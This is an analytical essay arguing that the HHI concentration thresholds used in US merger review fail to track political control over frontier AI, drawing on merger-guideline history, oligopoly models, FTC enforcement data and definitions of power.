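# Why antitrust HHI thresholds fail to register political control over AI

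## The index, the 1,800 threshold and the argument against using it for politics

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market's business is in a few firms, on a scale from 0 to 10,000. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which review mergers, call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. They presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

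Economists have begun to compute the same index for the markets that supply artificial intelligence. Part of the interest in these figures is about political power rather than prices. Some people fear that whoever controls the most capable AI systems could use them to control citizens and governments, and the index seems a convenient way to monitor that risk because it already carries legal weight. The argument against this use is that a company can gain a decisive lead over all others in a market well below 1,800, and that even a market far above 1,800 may not give anyone power over others.

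### How the index works

To compute the HHI, take each firm's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Six equal firms score 1,667, because each has a 16.67 percent share, which squares to about 278. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, a single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores near zero. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) uses the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. This is a little more than four equal firms would score because squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so a firm that doubles its share quadruples its contribution.

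The economist Albert Hirschman introduced this sum in 1945 while working on trade as a source of state power, and Orris Herfindahl came to it later. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the economist Morris Adelman pointed out in 1969 that the reciprocal of the index gives an effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. With shares in percent, this is 10,000 divided by the HHI. The uneven market above has an effective number of about 3.8. The "highly concentrated" threshold, an HHI of 1,800, corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms.

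The effective number is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, but markets with the same HHI can have very different structures. Take a market in which one firm has 40 percent and sixty others have 1 percent each. Its HHI is 1,600 + 60 = 1,660, almost exactly the score of six equal firms, although the two markets would look very different to someone who has to deal with the leader. The HHI does limit the leader's share. One firm's squared share cannot exceed the total, so in any market at or below 1,800 the largest firm has at most 42.4 percent, which rules out a firm with half the market.

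The index also depends on what the shares measure and which market they cover. Antitrust lawyers calculate shares within a relevant market, meaning the set of products and places among which buyers can switch, and they usually measure sales or capacity. The choice of market boundary can reverse the result. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

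A merger changes the index in a simple way. If firms with shares a and b combine, their two squares disappear and (a + b)² takes their place, so the HHI rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

When a firm with 20 percent of the market buys one with 5 percent, the HHI rises by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points. The rise exceeds 100 points only if the two shares multiply to more than 50. Two firms with 8 percent each meet that condition, since their product is 64, but two with 7 percent each fall just short at 49.

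### The 2023 guidelines and their predecessors

The governing statute, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, forbids one company to buy another where the purchase could do substantial harm to competition. The statute contains no HHI figure. The figures come from merger guidelines, in which the agencies explain how they decide what to challenge. The current version dates from December 2023, and its first guideline, published as the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, contains two presumptions. The agencies presume that a merger breaks the law if

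- the market's HHI after the merger is greater than 1,800 and the merger raised it by more than 100, or
- the merged firm's share is greater than 30 percent and the merger raised the HHI by more than 100.

Lawyers call this the structural presumption because it rests on the structure of the market rather than the firms' conduct. The merging firms can rebut it, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures exceed the thresholds. The guidelines do not bind courts, so an agency that wants to stop a merger has to persuade a judge.

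In a market of seven equal firms, the HHI is 1,429. If two of them merge, the index rises by 408 to 1,837, which is just enough to trigger the first presumption. If two firms merge in a market of eight equal firms, the index rises to only 1,563, which is too low to trigger it.

The second presumption can apply at an HHI well below 1,800. Suppose a firm with 28 percent of the market buys one with 3 percent, and the rest is split among sixty-nine firms with 1 percent each. The merger raises the HHI by 168, to only 1,030, but the agencies presume it unlawful because the merged firm has 31 percent. This counts against the criticism that the guidelines look only at the 1,800 threshold. The 30 percent figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) notes that the HHI rose by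 roughly 600 in that case, so some critics doubt that the precedent supports a trigger of 100.

The thresholds have moved twice in four decades, up and then back.

| Guidelines | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated | Rise that counts against a merger in a highly concentrated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1,000 to 1,800 | above 1,800 | 100 or more (challenge "likely") |
| 1992 | 1,000 to 1,800 | above 1,800 | more than 100 (presumption) |
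| 2010 | 1,500 to 2,500 | above 2,500 | more than 200 (presumption) |
| 2023 | 1,000 to 1,800 | above 1,800 | more than 100 (presumption) |

The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* were the first to use the HHI. After studying how firms' sizes vary within markets, the department chose thresholds of 1,000 and 1,800 because they corresponded roughly to markets where the top four firms held a combined 50 and 70 percent. It wrote that the numerical divisions "suggest greater precision than is possible" and that cases just above and just below a threshold raise comparable concerns. Between the two thresholds, the department was more likely than not to challenge a merger that raised the index by more than 100.

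The 1982 text also included a "Leading Firm Proviso", because the department saw that a dominant firm could buy a very small rival without exceeding the HHI standards. Under the proviso, the department would probably challenge a merger between the market leader and any firm with at least 1 percent of the market, provided the leader had at least 35 percent and was about twice the size of the next firm. In the market described earlier, with one firm at 40 percent and sixty at 1 percent, the index rises by 80 to 1,740 if the leader buys one of the sixty. The proviso would have covered that deal, but the 1992 guidelines dropped the proviso. Neither of the 2023 presumptions applies, even though the buyer now has 41 percent, because both require a rise above 100. The agencies could still challenge such a purchase today on other grounds, but without a presumption in their favor.

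In 2010 the agencies raised the thresholds to an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, which compares them with the newer rule. Under the 2010 thresholds, a merger in a market of five equal firms triggered the presumption because it raised the HHI to 2,800, while a merger in a market of six equal firms did not because the HHI reached only 2,222. The agencies also told firms in 2010 that they would ordinarily leave alone any merger that raised the HHI by less than 100 or left it below 1,500. The 2023 guidelines returned to the pre-2010 thresholds and omitted both assurances. The agencies explained that, in light of "experience and evidence developed since", the original thresholds better reflect the law and the risk to competition. They did not present that evidence alongside the claim, so it is hard to judge whether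 1,800 is a better threshold than 2,500 even for assessing competition.

The agencies kept the 2023 guidelines after the second Trump administration took office, despite speculation, described in WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), that they would withdraw them or rewrite much of them. On February 18, 2025, FTC chairman Ferguson told staff in *Merger Guidelines* (2025) that the guidelines "are in effect" and that guidelines which change with every administration become worthless to businesses and courts. His memo left room for later revisions. The acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote that the division would use the guidelines "until further notice", according to MLex's *DOJ antitrust division to continue to use 2023 M&A guidelines*.

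There is no sign of a revision since. The agencies opened an inquiry into new joint guidance in February 2026, but it concerns collaborations among competitors, not mergers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In July, Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still treated the 2023 text as the basis of merger review. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026) reports only procedural changes for July to September, such as narrower document demands and more settlements. The FTC also applies the guidelines to AI. In January 2026 one of its lawyers said they help the agency assess deals in this volatile field, according to Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

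Courts have done little to test the 1,800 threshold since its return. In *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, Quillian and Nabili (2025) reviewed the written opinions up to October 2025. Judges had cited the presumption with approval, but every merger in those opinions would also have been presumptively unlawful under the 2010 thresholds. In the FTC's case against the fashion company Tapestry, for instance, the agency's expert calculated a post-merger HHI of 3,646, an increase of 1,499.

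### What the index picks up in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), only a handful of companies can afford to do so because of the cost of hardware and data. A capability lead is the gap between one actor's best system and its nearest rival's, measured in performance or in months. A lead is decisive if rivals and governments acting together could not stop the actor that holds it.

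Akimitsu has computed the HHI for each layer of the industry. Use of frontier models is spread over a dozen providers and has an HHI of about 1,150. The cloud platforms that host most large training runs have an HHI of 1,410. Both figures fall in the moderately concentrated band, equivalent to about nine and seven equal-sized firms. The supply of physical inputs is much more concentrated. The HHI is 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and 8,100 for advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market has the maximum HHI of 10,000.

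The HHI for models depends on which companies one counts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an oligopoly in which five companies control the foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run). A market of five firms cannot score below 2,000, however evenly they divide it. So the same industry falls below the 1,800 threshold if one counts every company whose models people use, but above it if one counts only the leading companies. Neither count measures how far ahead the leader is, because the formula uses only market shares. If one company's next system were two years ahead of all others and the company had not yet sold access to it, the HHI for model usage would not change.

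### The argument in five steps

1. The HHI thresholds track harm to buyers, chiefly through higher prices.
2. Political control is a different thing. It is the ability to secure outcomes over the resistance of citizens, officials or states, including by deciding what AI systems may do and for whom.
3. A market with an HHI below 1,800 can contain an actor with a decisive lead.
4. A market with an HHI above 1,800 can be politically benign, in the sense that its dominant firm cannot use its position to control others without their effective consent.
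5. Therefore an HHI above 1,800 does not establish that anyone has political control, and an HHI below 1,800 does not rule it out.

The first two steps do not prove the fifth, because a measure built for one purpose can also serve another. An electricity meter, for example, records consumption but can also show whether anyone is at home. The first two steps do give a reason to expect that the HHI might not track political control. The threshold misses cases of political control if step 3 is right, and gives false alarms if step 4 is right.

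Each of those two steps needs only one sound example, which makes them fairly easy to defend but limits what they can prove. Every screening rule flags some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, and the officials who set the 1,800 threshold acknowledged this about prices. The five steps are enough to refute someone who treats 1,800 as a test of political danger, but someone who treats it as a rough warning can accept all five and keep using it, so long as the errors are uncommon. Whether they are uncommon depends on how often economic concentration and political power occur together, which constructed examples cannot show.

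The parts of the argument come from different sources, and the best source for the first step is the Justice Department's 1982 guidelines. Their unifying theme was preventing market power, which they defined as the ability to keep prices profitably above competitive levels. The 2023 guidelines are broader and list wages, working conditions, quality, innovation and choice among the benefits of competition, but not the independence of governments. The Congressional Research Service reads them as shifting emphasis from market power to market structure. "Price" in step 1 therefore has to stand for a wider set of harms to the people who trade with a firm.

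Step 2 has several sources. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, "including over the resistance of others". Their definition, adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, does not mention prices. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025), a post on an economics blog, lists the political danger of large firms as an independent justification for merger policy. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for a separate measure of who holds power over AI, cites a warning from the literature on power against measuring power as a single number or reducing it to resources such as money. Using the HHI to measure political control would make the first mistake and come close to the second. However, the same proposal praises the HHI as an example of how much a single, easily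 read figure can influence policy.

Stead and Hobbs also supply most of step 3. They list several ways AI could concentrate power, including a capability lead that one company or country builds up gradually, a sudden jump by one laboratory, and the seizure of AI systems by hacking or force. None of these requires a large market share at the start. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, argues in *Extreme power concentration* that no company today earns as much as 1 percent of the world's output, but that advanced AI could allow far more extreme concentrations of power than exist now. These are arguments about what could happen, and neither source frames its case in terms of HHI thresholds. Applying them to the 1,800 line is a further inference.

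Step 4 has the least support. The closest is Stead and Hobbs's distinction between acquiring power and using it to disempower a majority of people. They count the two as an extreme risk only when they occur together and become entrenched. This allows for a dominant firm that does no political harm, but they do not argue that such firms are common or say how to recognize one.

Akimitsu's figures somewhat weaken this step. A supplier or a state could do the most damage in the most concentrated layers of the AI industry, by withholding an input that nobody else can provide. The danger there is loss of supply rather than a higher price, which fits step 2, but a high HHI still identifies those layers. Akimitsu also cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm with market power has a reason to seek political power and the resources to get it, and that the two kinds of power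 then reinforce each other. If this effect is as strong as Zingales argues, the HHI would be worth watching even if steps 3 and 4 are both true.

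## What the thresholds were set to detect, and what reaches them

The argument's first step is that the HHI thresholds track harm to buyers, mainly through higher prices. That could mean that the officials who chose the thresholds wanted to prevent price increases, or that markets become more prone to price increases at an HHI of about 1,800. There is good evidence for the first reading and much less for the second.

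Hovenkamp (2026), in *Merger Law*, recounts that the Supreme Court's 1962 *Brown Shoe* decision treated a larger firm's ability to charge lower prices as a harm, because low prices injured smaller rivals. The Court later rejected that view, and merger law now protects against higher prices. This fits the consumer-welfare standard, the view that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on buyers through price, output, quality and innovation. Congress had partly political reasons for strengthening the merger statute in 1950, but the Department of Justice explained its 1982 thresholds in economic terms, describing the harm from market power as a transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers and a misallocation of resources.

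### How the index relates to prices

The link between the HHI and prices comes from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce while taking the others' output as given. Q is total output, P(Q) is the price at which buyers will take that output, and qᵢ and cᵢ are firm i's output and marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Firm i's profit is (P(Q) − cᵢ) × qᵢ.

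1. If the firm produces one more unit, it earns the margin P − cᵢ on that unit. The extra output also lowers the price slightly, by −P′(Q), on all of the firm's qᵢ units. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

 P − cᵢ = −P′(Q) × qᵢ

2. Divide both sides by P. On the right, qᵢ equals the firm's market share sᵢ times Q, and −P′(Q) × Q/P equals 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. This gives each firm's margin as a fraction of the price:

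 (P − cᵢ)/P = sᵢ/ε

3. Average these margins across the market, giving each firm a weight equal to its share:

 Σ sᵢ × (P − cᵢ)/P = Σ sᵢ²/ε = H/ε

H is the HHI with shares written as fractions, so 1,800 becomes 0.18. The shares are squared because each firm's share enters the average margin twice, once in the firm's own margin and once in its weight. If the elasticity of demand is 2, an HHI of 1,800 implies an average margin of 0.18/2, or 9 percent, which means nine cents of every dollar buyers spend is markup over marginal cost. At an HHI of 2,500, the average margin is 12.5 percent.

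In the formula, the margin rises in a straight line with H, with no jump at 0.18 or anywhere else. It also depends just as much on elasticity. A market with an HHI of 2,500 and an elasticity of 3 has an average margin of 8.3 percent, lower than in the market at 1,800.

A higher HHI can accompany a lower price. Suppose two firms each have a marginal cost of 40, and the price is 100 minus total output. Each firm produces 20 units, the price is 60 and the HHI is 5,000. One firm then finds a production method that cuts its marginal cost to 10. In the new equilibrium it produces 40 units and its rival produces 10, so their shares are 80 and 20 percent. The HHI rises to 6,800, but the price falls to 50. The average margin rises, as the formula requires, because the leader's cost falls by more than the price does, but buyers are still better off. A company that gains share through invention raises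 the index just as one that buys its competitors does, although the effects on buyers can be opposite.

### Where 1,800 came from

The officials who introduced the HHI in 1982 were thinking at least as much about collusion as about Cournot's model. *20 Years of Merger Guidelines Enforcement at the FTC*, by the FTC economists Scheffman, Coate and Silvia, says the index appealed because of its connection to George Stigler's 1964 article "Theory of Oligopoly". Stigler argued that because each member of a price-fixing group can gain by secretly undercutting the others, collusion lasts only if the members can detect cheating. They have to infer it from unexpected losses of customers. Detecting cheating is easier when a few large firms share the market, and Stigler related the chance of successful collusion to the HHI.

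Hovenkamp instead says the index rests strictly on Cournot's theory, which fit better with the older "Harvard School" of antitrust economics than with Stigler's Chicago School. The two accounts are compatible, since the same sum of squares appears in both theories, but the theories predict different harms. In Cournot's model, prices rise without any coordination because each large firm finds it profitable to hold back output, while in Stigler's they rise because firms coordinate.

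Neither theory yields the number 1,800. The Justice Department matched its two thresholds, 1,000 and 1,800, to an older measure, the combined share of the top four firms. It also expressed them as numbers of equal-sized firms, at least ten below 1,000 and no more than about six above 1,800. It left mergers below 1,000 alone because it thought that tacit coordination among so many firms is difficult and that the ban on explicit price fixing usually deals with other coordination. It wrote that concerns about concentration go from "significant" to "quite serious" between the two thresholds, but it did not say how large a price increase it expected at either one.

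In *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, Nocke and Whinston (2022) reviewed the history of the thresholds and found that the agencies had never clearly set out a theoretical or empirical basis for them. When the agencies raised the upper threshold to 2,500 in 2010, they said they were bringing the published thresholds closer to their actual practice. That made the guidelines more accurate, but it was not evidence about prices. In the comment *Herbert Hovenkamp on Revising the Merger Guidelines*, written during the first period when the 1,800 threshold applied, Hovenkamp complained that the HHI gives an illusion of precision in the analysis of coordination.

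### The change in the index and its level

A merger gives the combined firm a reason to raise prices, but it may also lower the firm's costs. Nocke and Whinston asked how much a merger must cut costs to leave buyers no worse off. The larger the necessary cut, the more suspicious an agency should be.

In Cournot's model the answer is short when the two merging firms are the same size. Each has a share s and therefore a margin of s/ε. For the price to stay where it was, the merged firm must want to keep producing what the two firms produced separately. It then has a share of 2s, so its margin must be 2s/ε. Marginal cost has to fall from P × (1 − s/ε) to P × (1 − 2s/ε), which is a proportional saving of

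s/(ε − s)

The merger raises H by 2s², so the necessary saving depends on that increase and on elasticity, but not on the other firms' shares.

In each of two hypothetical markets with an elasticity of 1.5, two firms with 8 percent shares merge. In the first market, twelve other firms have 7 percent each, and the HHI after the merger is 844. In the second, one other firm has the remaining 84 percent, and the HHI after the merger is 7,312. The index rises by 128 in both. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies would presume the second merger unlawful but not the first. Yet both mergers need the same cost saving, 5.6 percent, to leave buyers unharmed.

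Nocke and Whinston got similar results from two standard models in which firms set prices for differentiated products. These models are simple, so Nocke and Whinston also simulated mergers using estimates of how real customers choose among beers. Their data covered five brewers in 39 local US markets, and pairing the brewers in every possible way in each market gave 390 hypothetical mergers. For each one, they computed the cost saving needed to leave buyers no worse off and compared it with the HHI.

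In one version of the demand estimates, an extra 100 points of change in the HHI was associated with an extra 3.15 percentage points of necessary saving. An extra 1,000 points in the level of the HHI was associated with only 0.35 percentage points more, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Nocke and Whinston allowed for curved relationships, the level had a statistically significant effect, but the effect was often small and varied in direction. A rule based only on the change in the HHI did almost as well for buyers as one that blocked every harmful merger and no others.

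Nocke and Whinston also concluded that the thresholds are probably too lax. In the simulations, neither the 1982 nor the 2010 thresholds benefited buyers overall unless mergers cut marginal costs by at least 5 percent. They think 5 percent is optimistic for a typical merger, though they concede there is little solid evidence. If the saving is 3 percent, about two thirds of the simulated mergers that left the HHI below 1,500 harmed buyers, and the 2010 guidelines treated all of those mergers as safe. A low HHI therefore did not reliably rule out even the harm that the index was supposed to indicate.

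These results concern unilateral effects, which are price increases that a merged firm finds profitable without cooperation from its rivals. The level of the HHI might still help predict collusion, which was Stigler's concern. Nocke and Whinston accept this possibility but know of no general result that establishes it. The level might also matter to an agency that wants to stop only large price increases, because when fewer rivals remain, they replace less of the output that the merged firm withholds. When Nocke and Whinston tested this idea on the beer data, only one of their two sets of demand estimates supported it.

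More recent work points the same way. Koh (2025), in *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers*, derived a formula for the effect of a merger on consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. If the merger brings no cost savings, then approximately

change in consumer surplus = −ρ × change in HHI

The coefficient ρ depends on the size of the market, how strongly buyers respond to price and the merging firms' shares, but not on the level of the HHI before the merger. In the simplest case, ρ is proportional to 1/((1 − a)(1 − b)), where a and b are the two firms' shares as fractions. A merger of two 10 percent firms and a merger of a 50 percent firm with a 2 percent firm both raise the HHI by 200 points. The factor is 1.23 for the first merger and 2.04 for the second, so the second does about 65 percent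 more harm.

That comparison matters for AI, where large companies often buy small ones, but economists disagree about it. Scheffman and colleagues think the HHI probably exaggerates the danger when a larger firm buys a very small one, unless the small firm is an unusually aggressive competitor or has low-cost spare capacity. Koh's result depends partly on the assumption that customers who leave one firm move to the others in proportion to those firms' market shares, which makes it easier for the rest of the market to drop out of the formula. The beer simulations do not assume this, so they are better evidence that the level matters little, although they cover only one industry.

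### What the FTC challenged in practice

The FTC's records seem at first to show that 1,800 is not a real boundary, because the agency challenged many mergers below it. The FTC's *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) covers mergers between competitors that the agency investigated in depth from 1996 to 2011. The agency sought to block or modify the merger in 56 of the 140 cases (40 percent) where the HHI would have ended below 1,800.

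The FTC counted markets, although Nocke and Whinston describe these cases as mergers. The 264 mergers it covered involved 1,372 markets, and the HHI was available for 1,359 of them. A merger of two oil companies can affect dozens of local fuel markets, and 17 oil mergers account for 283 of the markets. Separating the oil markets from the rest changes the result.

| HHI after the merger | All markets challenged | Oil markets challenged | Other markets challenged |
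|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,800 | 56 of 140 (40%) | 56 of 97 (58%) | 0 of 43 (0%) |
| 1,800 to 1,999 | 34 of 57 (60%) | 34 of 44 (77%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
| 2,000 to 2,399 | 68 of 117 (58%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 20 of 57 (35%) |
| 2,400 to 2,999 | 99 of 138 (72%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 69 of 103 (67%) |
| 3,000 to 3,999 | 153 of 214 (71%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 132 of 192 (69%) |
| 4,000 to 4,999 | 104 of 119 (87%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 102 of 117 (87%) |
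| 5,000 to 6,999 | 255 of 285 (89%) | 11 of 11 (100%) | 244 of 274 (89%) |
| 7,000 and above | 286 of 289 (99%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 274 of 277 (99%) |

All 56 challenges below an HHI of 1,800 were in oil. Outside oil, the FTC challenged nothing below 2,000, even though the 13 non-oil markets between 1,800 and 1,999 all had increases of at least 100 points and so essentially met both thresholds of the presumption in force for most of the period. Hovenkamp's complaint that the agencies routinely permitted such mergers was accurate.

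The FTC began challenging mergers in oil markets at an HHI several hundred points lower than in other industries. An earlier tabulation, FTC (2004), divides the oil markets of 1996 to 2003 into finer HHI ranges. The agency challenged mergers in none of the 20 markets below 1,400, 19 of the 30 between 1,400 and 1,599, and 36 of the 45 between 1,600 and 1,799.

Concentration alone also did not decide whether the FTC challenged a merger. In mergers that involved no more than three markets, FTC staff judged that new competitors could easily enter 45 markets, including ten with an HHI between 5,000 and 6,999, and the FTC challenged none of the 45. It challenged 111 of the 114 markets where customers had made strong and credible complaints, compared with 53 of the 122 where they had not.

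These figures cover only mergers that worried the agency enough to investigate in detail, so they do not give the challenge rate for mergers in general. They also describe what officials did, and officials who believe in a threshold will tend to act on it. The rise in challenge rates with the HHI is therefore weak evidence that higher concentration causes higher prices.

The first step of the argument needs rewording. The thresholds were meant to catch price harm, and in Cournot's model the HHI has an exact relationship with price margins. But 1,800 was converted from an older measure of concentration, and the level of the HHI is a weak guide to which mergers will raise prices. The threshold is therefore not finely tuned to prices, and the argument can't reject it for politics on that ground. A better objection is that nobody has shown 1,800 to be a boundary for either price harm or political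 harm.

When agencies assess a merger's effect on prices, they can use the change in the HHI, which is more informative than its level. They can't do this when the concern is a company's existing position, because there is no merger whose effect on the index they could measure.

### Power gained without a merger

The presumptions apply only when one firm acquires another, or acquires part of its business. Suppose ten firms each have 10 percent of a market, for an HHI of 1,000. One of them releases a much better product and grows to 55 percent, while the other nine shrink to 5 percent each. The HHI is now 3,250, far above the threshold, but there is no merger to challenge. If the leader then tried to buy a rival, which would raise the index by 550, the agencies would presume the deal unlawful. They would not presume a merger between two of the small firms unlawful, since it would add only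 50.

A breakthrough in training an AI system is internal growth, which involves no purchase. A government order can also transfer control without a purchase. If a government required the leading AI company to reserve its best system for one ministry, there would be no acquisition to review. Antitrust law also does not bind the US government. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service is not subject to antitrust liability because it is part of the federal government.

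Even an outright purchase leaves the HHI unchanged if the buyer has no sales in the market. The buyer could be an arms manufacturer or a billionaire, and the AI company could have 40 percent of its market. This makes some sense for prices, because customers have as many sellers to choose from as before, but the new owner's identity may be the most important fact about the deal for political control.

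AI companies can also take over much of a rival's business without buying it. In a license-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a smaller company's technology and hires its leaders and many of its staff, while the smaller company continues to exist.

Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, a company that built large language models, in March 2024. It hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and licensed Inflection's models. The price was reportedly about $650 million. In December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia made a larger deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder, president and other staff, for a reported $20 billion. Groq kept its name and its cloud business.

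Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases of assets as well as shares, so an agency could still argue that the license and the hiring together amount to an asset purchase. That case would be hard to make because employees are free to change jobs and a non-exclusive license leaves the smaller company free to deal with others. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did treat the Inflection deal as a merger. It concluded in 2024 that a team and its know-how could count as a business, but cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition.

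The HHI would probably have added little to the review of the Inflection deal, whatever its legal form. If Microsoft had 20 percent of the relevant market and Inflection 1 percent, a full merger would have raised the index by 40 points, short of the 100-point threshold. The legal form could have mattered more for Groq. If Nvidia had 80 percent of its market, buying a rival with 1 percent would have raised the index by 160 points and triggered both presumptions. These shares are illustrative, and an agency would first have to decide which chips or models belong in the market. In either deal, the buyer may have wanted researchers and designs whose value did not yet show up in sales, and the index does not measure that value.

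### Other merger rules and the Sherman Act

Supporters of using antitrust law against concentrated power can fairly object that the 1,800 threshold is only one part of that law. The 2023 Merger Guidelines contain ten other guidelines, three of which cover situations for which the HHI is poorly suited.

One guideline concerns mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position. The agencies can use it when a dominant firm buys a small company that might become a serious competitor, even if the small company has almost no sales today. If the leading seller of AI models tried to buy a start-up with a promising new training method, this guideline would be more useful than the HHI. It would be much harder to apply to a company with a large technical lead but 8 percent of sales, because that company does not dominate a market in the usual sense. It would not apply at all if the leading seller invented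 the new method itself.

Another guideline lets the agencies examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. Suppose a firm with 30 percent of a market buys ten rivals with 1 percent each, one at a time. The first purchase raises the HHI by 60 and the last by 78, so no single purchase raises it by more than 100. Together they raise it by 690 and give the firm 40 percent of the market. Hovenkamp points out that this was an old concern of merger law. Standard Oil and American Can became dominant by buying many smaller firms, and in 1955 Stigler argued that the Clayton Act was meant to stop such a firm before it reached dominance. The guideline closes a gap in the thresholds, but only for firms that grow by buying others.

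The third concerns partial ownership. A minority stake can give an investor a seat on a rival's board, access to its confidential plans or a reason to compete with it less fiercely. This matters in AI, where several large companies own parts of model developers. It is hard to tell from the FTC's enforcement data how often it acts against such stakes, because the data leave out cases where the concern was influence through partial ownership. The guideline can address an investor's influence over a company, but only if someone acquires a stake and the agencies show a threat to competition. If an investor gained influence over how an AI system treats voters or officials but did not weaken competition, the guideline would not apply.

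Section 2 of the Sherman Act goes further, because it applies even without an acquisition. It prohibits monopolizing a market and attempting to do so. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a firm monopolizes a market if it has the power to control prices or exclude competition, and gained or kept that power deliberately rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. So the law could apply to an AI company that used exclusive contracts to deny its rivals chips or customers, but not to one that took the lead by doing better research.

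Market share is a further obstacle. Courts have no fixed minimum for monopoly power, but they seldom infer it from a share below one half, and no firm can have half of a market whose HHI is 1,800 or less. A monopolization case is therefore also hard to bring in the moderately concentrated markets that the merger presumptions mostly do not cover. The government can win an attempted monopolization case against a firm with a smaller share, but it must then prove a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success.

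Scheffman and colleagues describe the FTC's campaign in the 1970s to use monopolization law against concentrated industries, including the major cereal makers and oil companies. The FTC also accused DuPont of expanding its capacity to preempt competitors, which is similar to a current worry about AI companies that build enormous data centers. The agency lost or abandoned all of the major cases. Scheffman and colleagues think it learned from them that evidence about market structure is unlikely to win a monopolization case by itself.

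The government has done better when it could point to specific conduct. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The remedies, issued in September 2025, also restricted exclusive deals for Google's AI assistant, Gemini. A delay of almost five years is tolerable when the harm is a lack of competition in search, since a court can still open the market afterwards. The same delay would be far more serious if a company's lead in AI lasted only a year but was large enough for the company to put itself beyond the reach of courts in that time.

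## What political control is and how it differs from market power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance", a definition Stead and Hobbs adapt to AI. Political control is narrower, because the resistance has to come from citizens, officials or states.

Resistance matters because an actor that gets its way only when everyone agrees has shown no power. If an AI company asks for new power stations that the government had already decided to build, the company did not control that decision. Control is also an ability, so someone can have it without using it, and philosophers who understand freedom as non-domination consider even unused control a harm. Control also varies by subject. A company might be able to dictate how a health ministry handles patient records but have no say over who wins the next election.

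Manipulation is a hard case for this definition. Stead and Hobbs list epistemic power, meaning control over facts and knowledge, as one form of power. If most people got their news from one AI system, whoever controlled it might never meet resistance, because people would never learn that they had something to resist. It seems right to call this political control if people would have resisted had they known. But an observer then has to judge what people would have done, which is much harder than watching what they do.

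### Four things that are not political control

Market power, wealth, lobbying influence and technical capability can each help an actor gain political control, but an actor can have any one of them without having political control or the other three.

The owner of the only gas station on a remote road has market power and can charge well above cost, but can't make the mayor do anything. A lottery winner who puts $500 million into government bonds sells nothing, so has no market power. The winner could spend the money on politics, but voters and officials could still refuse to do what the winner wants. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only American Samoa.

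Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group founded in 1980, sold nothing and was far from rich, but it had lobbying influence. In 1984 it helped persuade Congress to push the states toward a minimum drinking age of 21. The group did not control Congress, which could have refused. Congress did control the states on this one question, because it made refusal expensive by threatening to withhold up to 10 percent of their federal highway money if they kept a lower age. South Dakota challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987, and by 1988 every state had complied.

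The scientists who developed the atomic bomb had the capability to build it but did not control its use. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. They had knowledge that almost nobody else in the world had, but the government used the bomb within weeks.

Political control can also exist without the other four. In August 2020 Colonel Assimi Goïta and other officers took power in Mali by arresting the president, which would not have immediately changed the HHI of any market there. The officers had soldiers, but no product, no great fortune, no lobbyists and no technology that their neighbors lacked.

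Such clear cases are rare among large companies, which tend to have money, market power and lobbyists together. But they show that evidence that a company has one of these is not enough to establish that it has another.

### The index began as a measure of national power

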